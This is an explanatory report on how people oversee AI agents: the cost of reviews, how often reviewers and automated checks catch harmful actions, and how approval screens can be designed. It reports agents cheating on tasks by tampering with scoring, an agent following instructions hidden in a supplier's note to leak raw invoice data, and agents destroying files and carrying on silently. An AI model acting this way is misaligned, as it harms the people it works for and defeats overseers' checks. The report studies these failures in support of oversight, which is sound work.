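Only approval before the action lets a person stop an irreversible loss case by case, but it also takes up a reviewer's time on every good action. Michael Schrage of MIT proposes a theoretical version called Reflective Escrow, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes as holding both the proposed decision and its reasoning until someone has looked at them.

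An agent can act without waiting when a person reviews the action afterwards. This suits drafts, internal records and anything else that a person can easily correct. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo.

Escalation on a warning sign lets the agent carry on until something looks wrong, such as a changed bank account or an amount far above a supplier's usual bill. The reviewer sees fewer cases, and a larger share of them are real problems. However, the method fails if the warning sign is missed. An agent that does not recognise its own mistake will not report it, and the agent that deleted the other team's file reported nothing. Ordinary software can check for warning signs without relying on the agent's judgment or honesty, for example by comparing the account number with the one on the last invoice.

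A person can also approve a whole plan, for example to pay thirty listed invoices from one account on Friday. The reviewer then checks all thirty payments at once and can notice problems they would miss by looking at each payment alone, such as two invoices for the same delivery. But agents revise their plans when they hit errors, so the approval gives little protection unless software blocks any payment that is not on the list. Plan approval differs from batch ownership, where one person is responsible for a day's actions without having seen them all in advance.

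### One check for a whole chain of steps

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group tasks, with human input at the start and the end. They explain why with a model built with three colleagues, which treats a job as a sequence of steps (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*). A person can do a step by hand, have an AI do it and check the output, or let the AI pass its output straight to the next step. In the paper, a chain is a run of AI steps in which a person checks only the last one.

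Suppose that each attempt at the chain costs a person t minutes of prompting and checking, and that the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ. The person repeats the attempt until every step succeeds, so the expected time is

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

A data scientist might have an AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. If each attempt takes six minutes of her time and the AI succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, checking only the finished report takes her about 7 minutes on average, including any repeat attempts. Checking all three steps separately would take about 19. In the model, an extra step adds no checking time per attempt and only makes failure a little more likely. Giving the AI a step that a person would do better can therefore save time overall.

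The order of the steps matters too. In one of their examples, the AI always succeeds at easy steps but succeeds at hard ones only one time in ten. A check takes one unit of time and doing a step by hand takes five. If ten steps alternate between easy and hard, the person checks the five easy ones separately and does the five hard ones by hand, which takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come first, a single check covers them all and the total falls to 26. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Shahidi tells Burnham that a single very hard step can undermine the whole operation.

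Demirer and colleagues also looked at data on occupations and on how people use Anthropic's models. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to one another, as the paper's model predicts. These data don't measure whether people's checks catch harm.

The model measures efficiency in working time and wages. It assumes that the person always recognises a failed attempt, and that the only consequence of a failure is another try. Both assumptions are reasonable for a draft report, which affects nobody until the person sends it. They do not hold for an agent that pays a supplier at step three of five, because a check at step five comes after the money has gone. The chain should end just before the payment, even if this adds a check.

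### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation can help decide whether an action should wait. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. A reviewer with catch rate d stops that share of the harmful actions, so on average a review saves p × d × L. It costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. She will also refuse some good actions by mistake. If she does so with probability f, and each mistaken refusal costs B, this adds (1 − p) × f × B, where 1 − p is the chance that the action was good. Review pays when

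p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

The grades are inputs to this formula. Uncertainty raises p. If people can recover part of a loss, L is only the rest plus the cost of the repair. L should also include losses to customers and suppliers, whether or not the company has to compensate them.

In an example with invented inputs, a €20,000 payment has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful (p = 0.002). A review costs €4, the reviewer refuses 1 per cent of good payments, and each such refusal costs €50. The expected cost of reviewing a payment is therefore 4 + 0.998 × 0.01 × 50, or about €4.50. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of harmful payments saves €32 per payment on average, far more than the review costs. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, a figure from a published test of reviewers, the saving is €5.44, slightly more than the cost. At 5 per cent, it is €2, less than the cost. The break-even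 catch rate is about 11 per cent.

The company can also use the formula to set a threshold. If the other inputs stay the same, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent should see payments above about €2,800, while one who catches 13.6 per cent should see only those above about €16,500.

A warning sign changes the result because harmful payments are more common among those it flags. Suppose software flags 50 of every 1,000 payments, including 60 per cent of the harmful ones. The chance of harm is then 2.4 per cent among flagged payments and less than 0.1 per cent among the rest. Every review costs about €4.50, and the table shows the average saving from each.

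| Catch rate | Any payment | Flagged payment | Unflagged payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €32.00 | €384.00 | €13.47 |
| 13.6% | €5.44 | €65.28 | €2.29 |
| 5% | €2.00 | €24.00 | €0.84 |

The company should review every payment if it has a good reviewer. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent, reviewing only flagged payments leaves the company about €3,040 better off per 1,000 payments, compared with about €940 if she reviews them all. Even a reviewer who catches 5 per cent is worth having for flagged payments.

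The choice between approval beforehand and review afterwards depends on how much of a loss people can recover. If the catch rate and the cost of a review are the same either way, approval beforehand also saves the part of the loss that people can't recover, but it adds the cost of mistaken refusals, here about €0.50 per payment. At a catch rate of 80 per cent, if the company can recover 95 per cent of a bad payment, approval beforehand saves an extra €1.60 per payment and is the better choice. If the company can recover 99 per cent, the extra saving is only €0.32, and review afterwards is better. Any cost of delay favours review afterwards further.

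The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company. An action that could cause such a loss should wait for a person, or be off limits to the agent, even if the average saving is small. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although reviewers have less time for each case when they get more of them. A new gate can therefore show a net saving in the formula while lowering the catch rate at older gates. Pan also notes that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

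### What a review costs

Pan's figure that oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable costs of a customer-service agent in banking comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up another 20 to 25 per cent. These percentages exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, does not say how many agents it studied or how it measured their costs.

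Other figures in the article allow a rough guess at c. McKinsey puts the cost of onboarding bank customers with a conversational agent at $10,000 to $15,000 for 2,500 customers a year and $15,000 to $20,000 for 5,000, so the additional customers cost about $2 each. McKinsey also expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of onboarding runs. If oversight is 70 to 75 per cent of the $2, and each customer takes one run, a review costs roughly $7 to $15. These numbers may describe different agents, but they suggest that €4 is optimistic when the reviewer is an expert, and that at €10 a review the person who catches 13.6 per cent would no longer save more than she costs on unsorted €20,000 payments.

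McKinsey gives no figures for the losses that oversight prevents, so a large share of costs going to oversight does not show that a company reviews too much. The reviews may prevent losses many times larger than their cost, or none. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler, because companies tend to focus on the cost of tokens, which is more visible.

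### How likely an agent is to do harm

The chance of harm depends partly on the model inside the agent. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests (Gray Swan, 2026). Gray Swan says it funds the tracker itself, but it also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories. The tracker includes the share of runs in which agents built on 20 different models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

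Cheating rates differ greatly between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. The figures for individual models are imprecise. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, which is too wide to rank the best models reliably but does not put the gap between the best and the worst in doubt.

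Rates differ in other scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, where Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time and the next most honest model 39 per cent. The ranking of models also depends on the risk being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers compromised it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, against 94.3 per cent for an open Nvidia model. For an agent that reads invoices from strangers, resistance to prompt injection may matter more than a low cheating rate.

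None of these rates can be used as p. The scenarios give an agent an opportunity to cheat, which everyday tasks may not. Many cheats also do little damage, and a cheating test does not measure the harm from honest mistakes or fraud by outsiders. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. Nobody has published how often agents get such opportunities in an accounts department.

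The rates can still show when a change of model should prompt a change of policy. Suppose that one payment in 100 gives the agent a chance to cheat, and that one cheat in ten causes the full €20,000 loss. If the agent takes 4.1 per cent of those chances, p is about 0.00004, and a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the cheats saves an average of €0.66 per payment. If it takes 62.8 per cent, p is about 0.0006 and she saves about €10. The review costs about €4.50 either way, so it pays for itself only with the second model.

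A company's own records are a better source for p, but they take a long time to build up. Even if one payment in 500 is harmful, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 1,500 in a row will cause no harm. An agent that makes 50 payments a day takes a month to make that many, so a company can conclude little from a clean first month.

### When users write the rules

Somebody has to turn the grades into rules, and Yan tested whether people are safer under rules they have written themselves. The study had 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and purchases. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), for example by reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

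One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had already decided which actions could go ahead, and it sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

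| | Approve every action | Model decides first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, in seconds | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

The group that set its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time, because people had to set them up. All three groups completed most of the required actions and reported feeling in control.

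The rules protected people so little because most of them just sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When they were asked to approve overreach, they did so 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that had to review every action. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under user-written rules, a person had approved 133.

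Approval rates alone are not a fair comparison, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, which may have removed the most cautious answers. The overall blocking rates avoid this problem because they include everything that a "never" rule stopped. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment ended. Among those assigned at random, the gap from the first group was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written their own rules.

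Overreach was also not always harmful. In the group that approved everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Seven of the 18 actions were problematic, a far higher rate than a payments clerk would meet, and nobody stood to lose real money. A company therefore cannot use the 59.6 per cent as the catch rate in its own calculation.

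Companies can learn more from how people used "ask". Choosing it only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may well say yes, even though it looks like a cautious middle option. People chose it partly because the categories were broad, since "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user wanted. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for the private-information category, where "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. All the actions in that category were overreach, though people could not know this when they set the rule.

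Yan recommends narrower rules and an interface that shows which actions would need approval before the user chooses "ask". After several approvals for the same recipient, the software could offer to allow that recipient in future and keep asking about new ones. Under such rules, the invoice agent would make payments below a set amount to accounts the company has paid before, and would need a person's approval only for larger payments and changes of account.

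## Showing the reviewer what an approval will cause

When a coding agent's action waits at an approval gate, the reviewer usually sees the proposed command and buttons to allow or refuse it. She needs to know what will change if she allows it, but often can't tell from the command.

### Approving a script approves everything inside it

The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. They may install a program, but they may also delete a folder or copy a password. The reviewer sees the same short command in every case, and approving it allows all the instructions in the file to run.

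*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that is harmless in one project and destructive in another. A user asks an agent to clear away old build files and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A separate file in each project defines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. Even an expert could not tell from the command alone which of these would happen.

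Long commands can be hard to judge. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe asking OpenAI's Codex agent to replace one word in one file. The agent wrapped the edit in a chain of checks and error messages, which made a trivial change difficult to read. Codex also offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, the editing command inside the chain. A user who accepted would have approved any later edit made with that command.

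### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the others from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

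Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but told the user too little to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. Reports can have several causes, and mistakes by the model contributed to 168 of them and weak safeguards in the surrounding software to 218.

A better prompt would have helped in the 31 cases, but not directly in the 80, because those users no longer saw prompts. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because a session can produce hundreds of requests, and people who learn little from them stop reading them or switch them off. The alternative to these prompts is often no clearer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that commercial agents tend to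 offer only one way to avoid constant requests, an AI guardrail that users cannot always control.

Like the public complaints about agents, these reports do not give accident rates, but they suggest that a reviewer should not wait for the agent to admit a mistake. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68 per cent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In those that recorded whether the loss was recoverable, 40 per cent of losses were partly or wholly permanent.

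Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It lists the files that the agent created, altered or deleted, so the user can judge those changes rather than the command. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saw the list after each command and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, including a setup script that overwrote the project's settings, but the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed a user's attention 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about as often. A program played the user, so the tests don't show whether a person would have caught the three changes that the agent accepted.

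### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A list of changes works well when the latest command does the damage, but sometimes an action is harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

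The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. A standing policy that checked only the tool and the recipient would allow the request. The request breaks the user's rule because of what went into the file several steps earlier, which a prompt describing only the next step leaves out. A full log includes it, but the reviewer has to find the two or three relevant lines and connect them.

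Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the reviewer what her approval would cause. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. These details come from a recording of what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. A single statement above the buttons gives the combined effect, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen does not label the request a violation, so she still has to compare it with the restriction.

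In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones, for 960 decisions in total. The simplest screen briefly described the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third, a chronological log, also showed the user's restriction and every earlier event. The fourth, a ledger, arranged the same facts as the log differently.

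| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 68.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 73.3% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 77.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
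| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 80.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the log and the ledger, because they held the same facts and any difference in results should come from how those facts were arranged. People approved ten fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. After adjustment for task type, workflow length and differences between people and scenarios, the estimate was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger's arrangement may therefore have helped a good deal, done nothing or done slight harm. People were also about five seconds faster per decision with the ledger, and the evidence for this difference was slightly stronger. They answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7 against 76.7 per cent), but that gap could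 be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description. But reviewing the requests also took more time and effort. At median speeds, a reviewer with 240 requests a day would spend about 65 minutes on them with the short description, 133 with the ledger and 154 with the log. Reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the screens showed more information.

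Half of the requests were unsafe and nothing real was at stake, so, as with Yan's results, a company cannot assume its own reviewers would match the ledger group's 76 per cent catch rate. The ledger also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a link across several steps, as each group approved 7 of 30 such requests. One statement may be too short to explain a chain of files made from other files.

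The consequence statements in the experiment were always correct, because the researchers supplied them. In practice, software has to find the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported in six cases that it lacked the evidence to decide. When they withheld part of the record, it detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A reviewer with a tidy summary that omits the crucial fact might be worse off than one with a messy log, but the experiment did not test this. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should deliberately give people wrong summaries.

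### Simulating consequences before approval

The ledger shows how an action came about and what its immediate effects will be. A reviewer may also want to know its later effects. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that people who approve an agent's work one step at a time cannot see the later consequences, however much they care about them. It proposes that the agent simulate several possible futures and show them to the person before it acts.

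Suppose an agent planning a trip through several cities wants to book a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. An ordinary prompt would ask the traveller whether to book it. One proposal would also show her a 30 per cent risk of delay on that route, a later flight with no such risk for $50 more, and a flight into a different airport that she had not considered. The designer has to choose how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and in how much detail. Looking further ahead may reveal a missed connection on the third day, but errors build up with each simulated step.

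He and Lim present this as a proposal and have not tested it with users. The 30 per cent figure is an illustration. They warn that language models may invent outcomes, leave out important dependencies or produce forecasts that are too optimistic, and that comparing several futures takes effort. A wrong forecast could do more damage than no forecast, because a reviewer who reads "no delay risk" has a reason to stop checking.

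Tests on AI agents suggest this worry is realistic. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast whether an agent's next actions would break a safety rule. Because most actions were safe, some forecasters had high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky cases. Several got much worse at spotting risks more than one action ahead. When agents could consult a forecast before office-type tasks, safety scores rose for two of the four models tested and fell for the other two. In one recorded run, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further. Human reviewers may handle forecasts better or worse than these agents did.

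Where possible, it is safer to run the command and observe its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, reports what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. A language model, not a person, decides whether to approve. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command. When the approver received predicted effects, 3.9 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it also blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless ones. When it received observed effects, 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless ones. A company would probably soon switch off an approver that blocked six in ten harmless requests.

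This method has limits too. The sealed copy has no internet connection, so it can't show what a bank will do with a payment or how a customer will react to an email. Caper observes a single run, and a malicious program might behave harmlessly until it detects that it has left the copy. For a payment, ordinary software can calculate the immediate effects exactly, such as the new balance, and check whether the company has paid that account before, but the reviewer needs other evidence to judge whether the supplier is genuine.

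### What developers do when they oversee agents

People in these experiments only had to judge a request, whereas at work reviewing competes with everything else they have to do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, chosen because they regularly used coding agents in their jobs, for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show how capable people cope, but the sample is too small and specialised to show how common a habit is, and agents have taken on longer tasks since.

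Much of their oversight happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones that they could test. They rarely watched the agent work. Most of the checking came afterwards, and here the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as an account of what the agent had done, although an agent can depart from its plan.
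- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

The developers did this because there was a great deal of code, and code they had not written was slow to read. Each time the agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it and start over with a better prompt. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that nobody can check in full. That is fair, but trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas removes the check where the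 developer is least able to notice a mistake.

A larger and more recent survey suggests that developers take less care over approvals than over code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. It was higher among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents (70 per cent) than among those who were not (43 per cent). Only 20 per cent kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

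Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without careful review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. These developers may simply be more careful people, and the survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample. Still, the result fits the other evidence that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

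Reviewers can miss a fault even when they look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure. They often missed silent ones while feeling confident, in some cases because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault.

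A clearer display can even increase false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of a web-browsing agent's work to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

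### What an approval request should contain

Each item below adds to the reading time, so the full list suits the few requests that could do serious harm.

- **The user's own restriction, word for word.** The invoice request looked harmless until one compared it with "totals only". Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests on the screens that quoted the restriction, though those screens also added the history.
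- **The exact action, taken from the system's records.** Adding the precise details went with a fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 43.3 per cent. The agent's own account is a poor substitute: in an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering food believed a log that listed three items in the basket when there were two.
- **The effects, observed where possible.** The text of `make clean` is the same whether it deletes old build files or the whole project. With observed effects, Caper's approver blocked 1.0 per cent of harmless commands, against 61.8 per cent with predicted ones.
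- **The earlier steps that matter, joined to their result.** The ledger's advantage over a log with the same facts is promising but uncertain. Where one file was made from another over several steps, the request should set out the whole chain, because a single statement did not help there.
- **Links to the evidence, with gaps marked as gaps.** Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed seven of 120 violations and could not decide on six, so a reviewer needs a way to check its summary and to see what it doesn't know.
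- **A check that could expose the likely fault.** Dissanayake and colleagues' participants ran checks that could not reveal the problem. For a payment, the request could put the new account number next to the last one the company used.
- **A label on every forecast.** It should say that the outcome is a prediction, how far ahead it looks and what it is based on, since Zhao and colleagues found that forecasters missed risks and an agent took a zero-risk forecast as reassurance.
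- **Whether anyone can undo the action.** Two fifths of the losses in Zhong and colleagues' reports, where the outcome was known, were at least partly permanent.
- **The full reach of "don't ask again".** A user who approves one edit should be able to see that the button would also allow every later edit made with the same command.

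## Measuring whether reviewers catch harmful actions

A clear approval request gives reviewers a fair chance of catching a harmful action. To measure how often they do, an organisation has to show them cases where it already knows the right answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind in which reviewers did badly.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

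Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers approved or refused permission prompts in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

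Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent (95 per cent interval about 12 to 16 per cent). Auto mode, an automated check that can replace permission prompts in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent through.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late group contained more testers who were already careless.

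Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every harmful action until she has done a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a limit of 25 reviews, sending her all 125 test actions let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending her only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions let 42 per cent through. More review therefore made the modelled system less safe. This result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and Turan knew of no measured curve for people who review agents. Anthropic's two figures are a rough start on one, but only about 17 per cent of its testers caught the command early on, whereas the modelled reviewer starts by catching everything. Shorter shifts might have kept the testers' catch rate near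 17 per cent, which is still poor.

### What a person adds to an automated check

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
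| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company lets a command run only when the person and the check both allow it, together they stop 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 per cent), six more than the check stops alone (89.0 per cent).

Testers refused 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the check missed, against 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, not 6. So people tended to miss the same commands as the check, and a second reviewer who misses the same things as the first adds little.

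Whether the check or the person makes the final decision matters much more. If the check's refusals only triggered a prompt, and people answered it as they would any other, a command would be stopped only if both the check and the person refused it. The combined catch rate would then be 137 out of 1,053, or 13.0 per cent. A warning from the check would probably make people more careful, but Anthropic did not test this. In auto mode, a refusal normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, the user can proceed only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

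### How the check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the check. Actions that only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review and undo those with version control. Most other actions go to a language model that judges them in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about the actions the first one flagged.

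The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

In March, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise every deletion that might tidy it.

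The permission gate's catch rate varies greatly with the cases it reviews. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in April on requests with a clear general aim but a vague scope, such as an instruction to cancel old jobs on a shared computer cluster.

| Test of the check | Harmful actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, August | 1,053 | 89% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 94% |
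| Real cases of an agent overstepping, March | 52 | 83% |
| Vague requests, April (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 19% |

More than a third of the actions in Ji and colleagues' test were file edits, which the check does not examine. Even among the actions it did examine, the check missed 70 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones. Anthropic strengthened the check between April and August, so the test cases may not explain the whole gap in results. Still, a vendor's catch rate on obvious dangers does not show how a check will handle ambiguous instructions, which are common at work.

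Anthropic relies heavily on automated review of its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers such numbers as a measure of how well the company oversees its agents. The numbers show how much the monitors cover, but a block rate of one in 47,000 could mean either that the agents rarely do harm or that the monitor rarely notices it. Only tests with known cases can show which is true.

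### Would reviewers do better at work?

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. By the autumn, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but readers can't fully check them, because Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones it used. It also doesn't report how often the testers, or the check in the same sessions, refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

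The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have realised that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Somebody working on her own company's database has more reason to read a prompt and knows better which commands look out of place. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and deadlines may make people at work less careful than paid testers.

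The experiment also covered only one kind of decision, a technical command that arrived without warning during other work. The 34 people in Yan's study who had to approve or refuse every action had a much higher catch rate, 59.6 per cent, but the rate varied by action. Twenty-seven refused to let the assistant announce in public that they were travelling and 22 refused to let it read private messages, while nearly all allowed the call to the airport. They read descriptions in plain language, had no other task and saw doubtful actions far more often than Anthropic's testers, who each saw one among possibly dozens of actions. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap, and neither experiment can separate their effects.

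The 13.6 per cent catch rate is good evidence that reviewing a routine stream of technical prompts can fail as a safeguard, but it would be a poor estimate of the catch rate for an accountant who sees six large payments a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Prompts, plans and larger choices

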